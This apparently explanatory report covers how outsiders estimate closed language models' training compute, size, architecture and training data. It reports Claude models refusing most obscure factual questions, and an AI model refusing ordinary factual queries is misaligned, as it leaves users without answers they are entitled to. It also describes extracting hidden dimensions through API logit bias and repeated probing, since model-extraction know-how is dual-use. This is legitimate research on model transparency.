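The calculation also assumes that ImageGPT used 16-bit numbers, which a V100 processes much faster than 32-bit ones. The number format can affect the estimate more than utilisation does. The medical language model MedBERT was trained on a single V100 for a week, but its paper does not report the number format or whether training used the chip's specialised circuits. Epoch AI thinks these missing details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

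Interruptions are another source of error. Meta's chips reached about 47% of their peak speed when actively training OPT-175B, but averaged only 26–29% over the whole run, including restarts. An outsider who knows just the start and end dates should therefore use a lower utilisation than one who knows the actual training hours.

### From architecture and data

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, since this requires no guess about utilisation. For most language models, a short formula is enough:

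training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token. If training goes through the data several times, each token counts once per pass.

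The short formula gives a higher figure than a full count for the larger version of the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models. That version had 213 million parameters and trained for 300,000 steps on 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens in all, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI adds up the operations layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in tables that convert words into numbers, because looking up these values takes almost no arithmetic. Without them, the formula gives 6.8 × 10^18.

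OpenAI separately estimated the Transformer's training compute at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP, about 10% above Epoch AI's estimate. Two groups of outsiders can therefore get nearly the same answer from one well-documented paper.

Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. The formula then needs the active parameters, meaning those that process a given token. *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives 37 billion active parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens for the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1-0528:

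6 × 37 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all the model's parameters would make the result many times too high. The figure also covers only pre-training, and DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which gets much of its skill from post-training. Epoch AI's database generally has the same limitation, because it records fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) in a separate column. This made little difference for most language models until 2024, because their pre-training took about 100 times as much compute as their post-training.

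Anyone can read the parameter count of an open-weight model, but outsiders know the number of training tokens only if the developer discloses it. For a closed model, both may be secret, and inferring its size from its answers adds uncertainty to the compute estimate.

### GPT-4 and the confidence grades

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training compute, so neither method could start from official figures.

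Epoch AI grades each database entry by how far the true value might lie from the estimate, with 90% confidence:

| Grade | Accuracy | Range around 10^25 FLOP | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3 times | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | the developer disclosed everything except utilisation |
| Likely | within 10 times | 10^24 to 10^26 | MedBERT, with its unknown number format |
| Speculative | within 31 times | 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 | GPT-4, estimated from secondhand reports |

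The top of the Speculative range is almost 1,000 times the bottom. The grade covers the parameter count and the amount of data as well as compute, and describes whichever of the three is most uncertain, so a compute figure with a low grade isn't always poor.

The best-known evidence of GPT-4's training compute is leaked data that the research firm SemiAnalysis analysed. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the data suggests that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so at 30–50% utilisation the training run would have used between 1.8 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

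This range is less than a factor of two wide, far narrower than the Speculative band. The arithmetic is as sound as it was for ImageGPT, but outsiders can't check whether the leaked figures are right or complete. For example, the 90 to 100 days might include interruptions or leave out a later stage of training.

Developers did not all stop disclosing details at once. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists 70 notable base models from 2023, and Epoch AI had a compute figure for 44 of them. The 26 models without figures are a problem for studies of trends, because companies have more to lose by disclosing details of their most advanced models than of older or smaller ones.

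### From benchmark scores

When a model's hardware and architecture are both secret, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It reads off the compute at which each curve matches the closed model's score, then combines the results. To check the method, it leaves out some scores and tests whether the fitted values remain reasonable. It can also narrow the estimate with evidence about how many chips the developer has.

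The curves are fairly flat, so small differences in score correspond to large differences in compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found a gain of about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 50% and a closed model scores 56%. The estimate for the closed model is:

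10^25 × 10^(6/12) = 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP

If the closed model's score is 3 points too high because of luck or special preparation for the test, the estimate is 1.8 times too high. The same error inflates the estimate more near the top of the S-shaped curve, where scores level off.

A better training method causes the same kind of error. Denain found that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 scored above the usual level for their compute. In a more extreme case, *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, describes matching the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times fewer FLOP. If the two models also have similar benchmark scores, an outsider using DeepSeek's model as the reference would overestimate the compute of Magic's by a factor of about 50, which is outside even the Speculative band.

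Epoch AI tries to reduce this error by comparing models of similar efficiency. For leading language models from 2024, it limited the comparison group to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. But a closed model's efficiency is unknown, so Epoch has to assume it when choosing the comparison group, and the estimate depends partly on that assumption.

Estimating compute from benchmark scores also creates a circularity problem for anyone studying how much compute contributes to performance. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, but its methods are so good that the model scores like others trained with 10^26. The benchmark method gives an estimate of 10^26. If a researcher adds this figure to a graph of scores against compute, the point falls on the expected curve. Compute then seems to explain the high score, and the data no longer show the improvement in methods.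 Epoch AI therefore labels these estimates and tells researchers to exclude them from such studies.

Mertens and colleagues avoid this problem in their comparison of 809 models by calculating compute from parameters and data. But this method only works for models whose size and data are known, and many of the leading models are closed.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, removes part of the circularity by combining scores from many benchmarks into one capability scale without assuming any relationship between capability and compute. The researchers also use the scale to estimate how fast training methods are becoming more efficient. That estimate still requires compute figures from another source, so it can't include models whose only compute figures are based on benchmarks.

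### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Each earlier whole-numbered GPT model used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 broke this pattern and used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. An outsider who estimated compute from test scores would probably have concluded that GPT-5 used more, because it was better at many tasks.

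Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At a peak of about 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation, the midpoints of these ranges give about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The LessWrong discussion gives a similar estimate of 100 to 200 times the 3 × 10^24 FLOP of DeepSeek-R1, or 3–6 × 10^26 FLOP.

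The case about GPT-5 is more indirect. New post-training methods, which appeared around September 2024, let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. For example, a developer that once needed 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for post-training could cut pre-training to 10, reducing the total from 101 to 11. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model because using them on one as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and time than it could manage under pressure from rivals.

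The number of available chips also limited how large a model OpenAI could train. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that using 100 times GPT-4's compute would require about 800,000 H100s running for months. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs in total at the start of 2025, and OpenAI needed many of those to serve users and run experiments. These figures rule out a training run with 100 times GPT-4's compute, but not one somewhat larger than GPT-4.5's.

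A comparison between two models can be more reliable than either estimate alone, because some errors affect both in the same way. If outsiders assume too high a utilisation for two OpenAI models, both estimates are too high but their order stays the same. But most of the evidence about GPT-5 concerned OpenAI's incentives and limits, so Epoch AI had good reason to call its conclusion likely rather than certain.

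OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released in November 2026, supports this. It gives the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly they predict the next token in the company's own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads the values from OpenAI's chart and notes that GPT-5.2's loss was close to that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older, while GPT-4.5's was close to that of the later GPT-5.5. So even GPT-5.2, which came after GPT-5, had a weaker base than GPT-4.5. That fits a smaller pre-training run followed by much more post-training.

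Loss can't be converted directly into compute, though. If OpenAI's methods had improved, GPT-5.2 would have needed less pre-training compute than GPT-4 to reach the same loss. But developers often train a small model for longer than is efficient because it will be cheaper to run, which raises the training compute. The chart may also mix two ways of dividing text into tokens, which would make the older and newer values hard to compare.

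The comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 also depends on what counts as training compute. Developers can use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the larger one's. If GPT-5 had been trained on GPT-4.5's outputs, counting GPT-4.5's compute would make GPT-5's total higher by definition. OpenAI's research compute probably rose between the two models in any case.

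### Frontier models in 2026

The record for known training compute did not rise for over a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, which would have raised the record to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP within twelve months. Either companies stopped increasing their largest runs at that rate, or they made larger ones that outsiders couldn't measure.

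Even the size of xAI's largest training run is disputed. Transformer reported that some people thought it might have reached 10^27 FLOP, while other estimates were closer to 10^26. The higher figure is about what 100 times GPT-4's compute was supposed to be, so the disagreement leaves it unclear whether anyone had made the next big jump in compute by 2025.

Companies have begun to release partial information. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026), Anthropic has disclosed that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and that many used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov replied that because the statement covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, a few of the strongest, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

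An upper limit for most models is much less informative than a figure for each, but still useful. Someone who assumed that every new Claude model followed the fivefold annual trend would have overestimated the training compute of many. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would pass 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Anthropic's statement suggests that strong models can stay below that level, so the number of leading models released is a poor guide to how many have passed it.

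OpenAI disclosed its losses but no compute figures. It attributed most of the sharp improvement in 2026 to long-term investment in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation. Without a breakdown, an outsider can't tell whether a lower loss reflects a larger run or better methods. Microsoft then reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test data, similar to GPT-5.6 Sol's. The two companies could have used very different amounts of compute to reach those losses.

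Epoch AI has also begun to estimate the total computing power each leading company uses. These totals can give an upper limit on the size of a training run, but the actual run may be smaller because a company can split its chips among many experiments or use them to serve customers.

### Reporting to regulators

The EU's AI Act uses a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Developers whose models pass it must report their compute estimate to the European Commission, but they don't have to publish it.

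Outsiders often can't tell whether a closed model has passed the threshold. If Epoch AI put a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and graded the estimate Speculative, the true figure could be anywhere from 10^24 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate for GPT-4 from leaked data is also above the threshold, but its Speculative range extends far below the threshold.

A published EU figure would include the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the formula based on parameters and tokens leaves out, so anyone comparing it with Epoch AI's figure would still need to adjust it. For a model like Olmo 3, the difference would be large.

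## Inferring a closed model's size and architecture from its answers, 2024–2026

The short formula for training compute uses a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. Developers of closed models usually keep the parameter count secret. Since 2024, researchers have tried to estimate it from a model's price and speed, the probabilities behind its answers, and how much it has memorised. They can check their methods on open-weight models, whose size is public.

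### Price and speed

To produce each token, chips must read a model's active parameters from memory and calculate with them, so a larger model is slower and more expensive to run on the same hardware. Inference economics uses this relationship to estimate a model's size from its price and speed ("inference" means running a trained model).

In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which produced 100–150 tokens per second for each user and cost $10 per million output tokens. The earlier GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60.

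A model's price can be used to estimate how many tokens a chip must produce to cover its cost. Erdil assumed that an Nvidia H200 chip costs $3 an hour. At $10 per million tokens, the chip has to produce 300,000 tokens an hour, or 83 a second across all users, to break even. If OpenAI charges twice its costs, the chip must be producing 167 a second. Erdil compared GPT-4o's price and speed with a model of how H200s would run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size. That is roughly 200 billion parameters if GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and cost $15 per million tokens, so Erdil put it at about 400 billion.

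Erdil warned that the GPT-4o figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The estimate depends on the assumed hardware and profit margin, and on GPT-4's undisclosed size.

Estimating size from price alone gives much worse results. *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, by Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, fits a curve to the prices of models whose size is public, but the curve explains only 46% of the variation. The estimated size grows with roughly the square of the price in the 2026 fit and the cube in the 2025 fit, so doubling the price makes the estimate about four or eight times as large.

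The researchers estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 has 46 trillion parameters, with a range of 14 to 150 trillion. Their estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro, which cost 12 times as much as GPT-5.2, was over 140,000 trillion, but they reject that figure because no other model in their data was so expensive. Their method also estimates that GPT-5.4 is less than a sixth of the size of GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.4 costs more, because the two models were released in different years and the method fits each year separately.

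Prices also change for reasons unrelated to size. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls about 5- to 10-fold a year because of market forces, better hardware and better algorithms. According to Willison (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and their predecessors both cost $10 and $50. These matching prices are more likely due to competition than to two companies repeatedly building models of the same size.

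### Output probabilities

Before a language model produces a token, it represents the text so far as a list of numbers. The length of this list is the hidden dimension, one of the main choices in a model's architecture. The model multiplies the list by a fixed table to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but if the hidden dimension is 4,096, every list of scores is a mixture of the same 4,096 lists. An outsider can therefore find the hidden dimension by collecting the scores for many prompts and counting how many of the lists are independent, which is the rank of the matrix they form. Suppose three prompts give the scores (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 3, 3) for the same three tokens. The third list is the sum of the first two, so the rank is 2. If every further prompt also gives a mixture of the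 first two lists, the hidden dimension is 2.

In 2024, teams led by Nicholas Carlini and Matthew Finlayson showed independently that this works through an API, the interface through which other programs use a model. They reconstructed the full lists of scores with logit bias, a setting that let users raise or lower the score of any token. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 50% and another token has 10%. Lowering the second token's score by 1 divides its weight by e, or about 2.72, which raises the first token's probability to 53.4%. From that rise, an outsider can calculate the second token's original probability:

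p = (e^(y − y′) − 1) / (e^(−1) − 1)

Here y and y′ are the logarithms of the first token's probability before and after the change. Repeating this for every token gives the full list for one prompt.

Most companies then restricted their APIs, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Users can no longer adjust the scores, and they see only the probability of the token the model produced.

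Ellis and colleagues designed a method, NightVision, to work under these restrictions. It sends the model strange prompts, such as mixtures of Arabic, Braille and emoji, that a very wide range of tokens could follow. Each call reveals the probability of one token, so NightVision repeats each prompt up to a million times. It then keeps a set of tokens that each appeared after every prompt in a large group. This gives a matrix with no missing entries, whose rank NightVision estimates.

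To find the number of layers, NightVision measures how long the model takes to process long prompts:

time ≈ α + β · L · ℓ² · d

L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt and d the hidden dimension, while α and β come from timing open models. The parameter count then follows from assuming a design like that of Meta's Llama models:

parameters ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With V = 128,000, d = 4,096 and L = 32, the two terms are 1.05 and 6.98 billion, for a total of 8.0 billion.

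Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. Its estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average, though exactly right for 4 models and within 10% for 12. For models above 3 billion parameters, the average errors in depth and parameter count were at most about 53% when the researchers supplied the correct hidden dimension. When NightVision used its own estimate, the error in parameter count was about 65%.

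The method needs more than 2 × 10^11 tokens per model, nearly all of them input. If GPT-6.2 Astra's API supplied the necessary probabilities, the bill at $8 per million tokens would be:

200,000 million tokens × $8 per million = $1.6 million

The largest tests used about 800 billion tokens, which would cost $6.4 million. Calls averaged about 40 tokens, so even the smaller budget of about 200 billion tokens would require 5 billion calls, which would take 19 months at 100 calls a second. A leading closed model probably also has a hidden dimension larger than the 4,096 of the largest test models, which would raise the cost further.

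Measurements of live services give another reason to doubt that the timing step would work on every closed model. NightVision's formula assumes full attention, in which the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. Epoch AI timed GPT and Claude models on prompts of 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol fits this pattern. Adding 10,000 tokens delayed its answer by another 0.14 seconds for a prompt of 100,000 tokens and by 0.32 seconds for a prompt of 1 million. For Claude Sonnet 5, the added delay was about 0.13 seconds at either length, so its total delay grew linearly. The timings for Claude Opus 5 were noisier but also consistent with linear growth.

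Epoch AI concludes that the Claude models rely much less on full attention than the GPT models do. Several open models do this by mixing in less demanding kinds of attention, but the timings don't show which kind Anthropic chose. NightVision would probably give the wrong depth for such a model. Ellis and colleagues found that Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 models needed a different value of β, probably because three-quarters of their attention layers use linear attention, a less demanding kind.

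### Obscure facts

A model cannot work out a particular museum's opening year from general principles, so if it answers correctly without searching the web, it has probably stored the year in its parameters. If the year could plausibly fall anywhere in a 500-year period, storing it takes about 9 bits (log₂ 500). Earlier experiments found that language models store roughly 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter. A model that had memorised 100 billion such facts would therefore need at least 250 to 450 billion parameters.

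Testing that many facts is impossible, so Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, uses a sample of 1,400 questions and a fitted curve. Many of the questions ask for the founding year of an institution or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li sorted the questions into seven levels of obscurity by checking which of six models, from very small to very large, could answer each one.

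After removing 89 faulty questions, Li tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Size explained 91% of the variation in their scores (R² = 0.91), and each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points. Suppose an open model with 1 trillion parameters scores 72% and a closed model scores 80%. The estimate for the closed model is:

10^12 × 10^(8/15.9) = 3.2 × 10^12

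The 90% prediction interval is a factor of 3.2 in either direction, so the closed model could have anywhere from 1 to 10 trillion parameters. Li also left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of them, but Nvidia's Nemotron-70B was estimated to have about 490 billion parameters. Above 1 trillion parameters, the curve is based on very few open models, so estimates for the largest closed models are even less certain.

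In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted scores better than active parameters did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), which makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts. But the formula for training compute uses active parameters, so Li's size estimates for such models can't be used in it directly.

Refusals make models look smaller because Li scores a refusal as ignorance. At one of the harder levels, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Claude Sonnet 4's overall score was 21.5 points lower, which corresponds to a more than 20-fold difference in size on the fitted curve. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

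Factual recall is still a better guide to size than most benchmarks, because small models keep improving at reasoning. Another team found that capability per parameter among open models doubles about every 3.5 months, a trend known as the Densing Law. Li found that models of a fixed size gained about 2 percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores on obscure facts at a fixed model size rose by 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33), compared with the roughly 1.3 points expected if the Densing Law applied to such facts. New methods have helped small models reason as well as older, larger ones, but there is no clear sign that they help models store more facts per parameter. Better training methods should therefore distort size estimates based on factual recall much less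 than they distort compute estimates based on benchmark scores.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The first version of Li's paper, in April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the analysis and found two main problems, one of which was in the scoring. That version subtracted points for wrong answers, but its code raised any negative score for a difficulty level to zero, although the paper said it did not. This raised small models' scores most, because they guess wrongly more often. It also flattened the fitted line of score against model size, so a high score corresponded to a much larger model.

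The critics also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because several people or places shared a name. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The critics do not consider this estimate reliable either. The finding that factual recall has not improved at a fixed model size held up in all their checks, although they point out that the Densing Law was never meant to cover factual recall.

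Li replied that he had produced the paper, code and data in about four days with AI agents and without any review. He tried other scoring rules and sets of calibration models, and the estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. A good fit to the open models doesn't show which estimate is right. One rule had an R² of 0.88 and gave 3.1 trillion, while another had an R² of 0.92 and gave 8.3 trillion. The critics found a third rule that fitted slightly better than either, but they thought its estimates for closed models were too low.

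Li conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The scoring in the revised paper no longer subtracts points for wrong answers, and the new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. That range reflects the scatter among open models but not the choice of scoring rule.

The models' ranking by size may be more reliable than the size estimates themselves. The revised paper estimates that GPT-5.5 is about four times as large as GPT-5.4. This fits SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, which describes GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's first pre-training scale-up since GPT-4.5 and says it costs twice as much as GPT-5.4.

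### Famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates only a lower bound on a model's size. The model predicts the next word after fragments of 4 to 24 words from 37 famous works, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Nearly all developers train on these works, so differences in accuracy should mostly reflect how much a model can memorise.

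Nikolić combines a model's accuracy on all the texts and fragment lengths into a single index, z, chosen to separate the models as much as possible. The fitted curve comes from 19 open models with dense designs, in which every parameter works on every token:

parameters in billions = 41.2 × e^(0.62z)

An index of 0 corresponds to 41 billion parameters and an index of 2 to about 142 billion. When Nikolić left out each dense model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size, so half the estimate serves as a lower bound. A second lower bound is the size of the largest dense model that the closed model beats consistently across the texts. The final bound is the higher of the two.

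The bounds held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models in the test, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. The method takes 123,000 short queries per model, which would probably cost less than $100 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all received a bound of 111 billion parameters. Nikolić suggests that OpenAI may have stopped making its models larger and improved them in other ways. The shared bound is weak evidence for this, because 111 billion is the size of one of the dense models in the comparison, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro received the same bound despite having 1 trillion parameters. The comparison also can't give a bound above 405 billion, the size of the largest dense model, and two Claude Sonnet models and Gemini 3 Flash all received that maximum.

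### The estimates compared

There are no NightVision estimates for closed models to compare with the others. GPT-4o's revised figure in the table comes from placing the model's score of 65.4% on Li's curve.

| Method | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Price and speed (Erdil) | 200 billion, within a factor of about 2 | – |
| Price alone (Premoli and colleagues) | – | 46 trillion (14–150 trillion) |
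| Obscure facts, first version (Li) | 720 billion | 5.3 trillion |
| Obscure facts, critics' correction (Sturb and LawrenceC) | – | 1.4 trillion (0.2–8 trillion) |
| Obscure facts, revised version (Li) | about 390 billion (120 billion–1.2 trillion) | 1.6 trillion (0.5–5.1 trillion) |
| Famous texts (Nikolić) | at least 111 billion | at least 433 billion |

For GPT-4o, a size between about 120 and 400 billion parameters would be consistent with every method except the first version of Li's. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate from price alone is almost 30 times Li's revised figure, and the two estimates' ranges don't overlap.

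The tests of obscure facts and famous texts both assume that memory depends mainly on size, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They can also disagree, as they did on Claude Haiku 4.5. It scored 7.2 points lower than Claude 3.5 Haiku on Li's questions, which would make it about a third of the size, but Nikolić's bound rose from 35 billion to 49 billion parameters. The newer model probably scored lower on Li's test because it refused to answer more often.

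### From size to the search for a design

You can't tell from even an exact parameter count how many designs the developer tried and dropped. Size helps in estimating research compute, but the errors multiply. A size estimate that could be 3.2 times too high or too low covers a tenfold range. If total compute is then 2 to 6 times that of the final run, the range for research compute is about 30-fold, even if the amount of training text is known exactly.

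A model's size doesn't show whether a larger model was used to train it. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by distillation, which means training a smaller model to match a larger one. If the larger model is never released, its training counts as exploratory compute.

Comparing successive releases gives some evidence of how often a developer redesigned its model. Li looked at rare facts that two models both got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. Models from different companies rarely did, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did 56% of the time, which suggests that they have the same parameters. In each of the four updates from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the new version matched the old one less than 10% of the time, so OpenAI may have trained or heavily reworked a base model four times. But each comparison rests on only 11 to 48 questions, and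 GPT-5.4 matched GPT-5.4 Pro just 10% of the time, although those two probably share a base.

In Epoch AI's timings, the quadratic part of the response time was 59% smaller for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI may have changed the architecture to use a form of attention that needs less computation, or it may only have changed the software that runs the model.

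## Inferring training data and the human labour in it

Outsiders can recover some facts about a closed model's training data from its tokenizer, tests of what the model has memorised, and court cases. The human labour behind the data is harder to estimate, because most of the people who did it never worked for the developer.

### The mix of languages and code

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. Companies with closed models often publish theirs so that customers can estimate the cost of a query. Most developers build tokenizers with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes (one per letter in English), counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs in a large sample of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats these steps until it has enough tokens, often 100,000 or more. The order of the merges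 depends on what was in the sample.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, work backwards from that order to the mix of data. As a toy example, suppose a developer built a tokenizer from English and computer code in unknown proportions. In every 1,000 pairs, English has 30 cases of "t" followed by "h", and code has 10. Code also has 60 cases of a semicolon followed by a new line, and English has none. If the semicolon pair comes first in the merge list, it must have been at least as common as "th". With *a* as the share of code:

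60a ≥ 30(1 − a) + 10a, so a ≥ 0.375

Suppose "th" comes next, ahead of a pair of brackets that occurs 40 times per 1,000 pairs in code and never in English:

30(1 − a) + 10a ≥ 40a, so a ≤ 0.5

Two merges place the share of code between 37.5% and 50%, and thousands more can narrow that range. In practice, outsiders have to count pairs in their own samples of each language, which differ from the developer's text, so some inequalities conflict. The method then chooses the proportions that violate them least in total.

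The team measured the error on tokenizers it built from known mixtures. With ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points per language, compared with 12 points for random guessing. The error was about 1.3 points for five kinds of mostly English data, such as books and web pages, which share much of their vocabulary. The error for ten languages rose to 1.7 points in a harder test, in which the team built the tokenizers from general web text but counted pairs in Wikipedia. The 1.7-point figure is probably a better guide to the error for commercial tokenizers.

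| Tokenizer | Code | Non-English text | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, also used for GPT-4 | 63% | 3% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | – | 39% | 7% |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 58% | 4% | 17% |
| Gemma (Google, open-weight) | about 26% | 28% | 13% |
| Llama 3 (Meta, open-weight), merges added to GPT-3.5's list | 30% | 48% | – |

These figures describe the tokenizer's data, which can differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for the first Llama model, but the method gives 23% for its tokenizer. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a mixture with more books. Developers also reuse tokenizers, as OpenAI did when it used GPT-2's for GPT-3. A tokenizer is therefore better evidence of what a developer wanted its models to handle than of what any one model trained on. It also can't show how many data mixtures the developer tried.

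Companies can withhold this information. Anthropic did not publish the tokenizer for Claude 3. According to *Train It and Forget It* (2025), a tokenizer doesn't need its merge list to run, and the vocabulary alone is harder to exploit. A company could therefore publish just the vocabulary and still let customers count tokens.

### Testing for a particular text

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest test measures the probability the model assigns to the text, because training on a text raises that probability. Researchers usually report a test's accuracy as its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

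A high AUC can be misleading if the two groups of texts differ in other ways. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, uses Wikipedia articles from before a cutoff date as training texts and later articles as outside texts. A program that only searched for recent dates could tell many of them apart without using the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *CheckMIABench* that such "blind" methods can far outperform published tests on the same benchmarks. Their benchmark uses open models whose developers released copies saved during training. It compares texts the model trained on before a copy was saved with texts it trained on afterwards. Both groups come from the same source, so date or style should not help tell them apart.

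The errors from badly matched texts are large and hard to correct. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) compares the same tests on matched and mismatched texts from seven domains. Each test's AUC changed significantly in three to six domains, with a largest change of between 0.09 and 0.42. On mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised one test's AUC by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31. An outsider who suspects a mismatch therefore can't tell whether the reported AUC is too high or too low.

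Many tests of whether a text was in a model's training data need the model's probabilities, which closed models may not provide. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test that needs only the model's outputs. It gives the model the beginning of a text and checks how many word sequences from the real continuation appear in the model's answers. The test works on closed models, but researchers still need well-matched texts to measure its accuracy.

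Long verbatim passages are much stronger evidence that a model trained on a text. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first *Harry Potter* book, meaning that in those parts it had at least a 50% chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens exactly. That requires an average probability of about 98.6% per token (0.986^50 ≈ 0.5), which is very unlikely unless the model trained on the text, probably many times. A model that can't reproduce a book may still have trained on it, because models memorise only a small part of their training data.

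### Evidence from copyright cases

Court records can show how a company acquired its data, which is impossible to learn by testing the model. One of the most detailed accounts is Judge William Alsup's June 2025 order in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by three authors. Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies of books, at least 5 million of them from the website Library Genesis. It later spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

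According to the order, Anthropic selected books from this library, made working copies, removed repetitive text such as headers and page numbers, and converted the rest into tokens. Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book.

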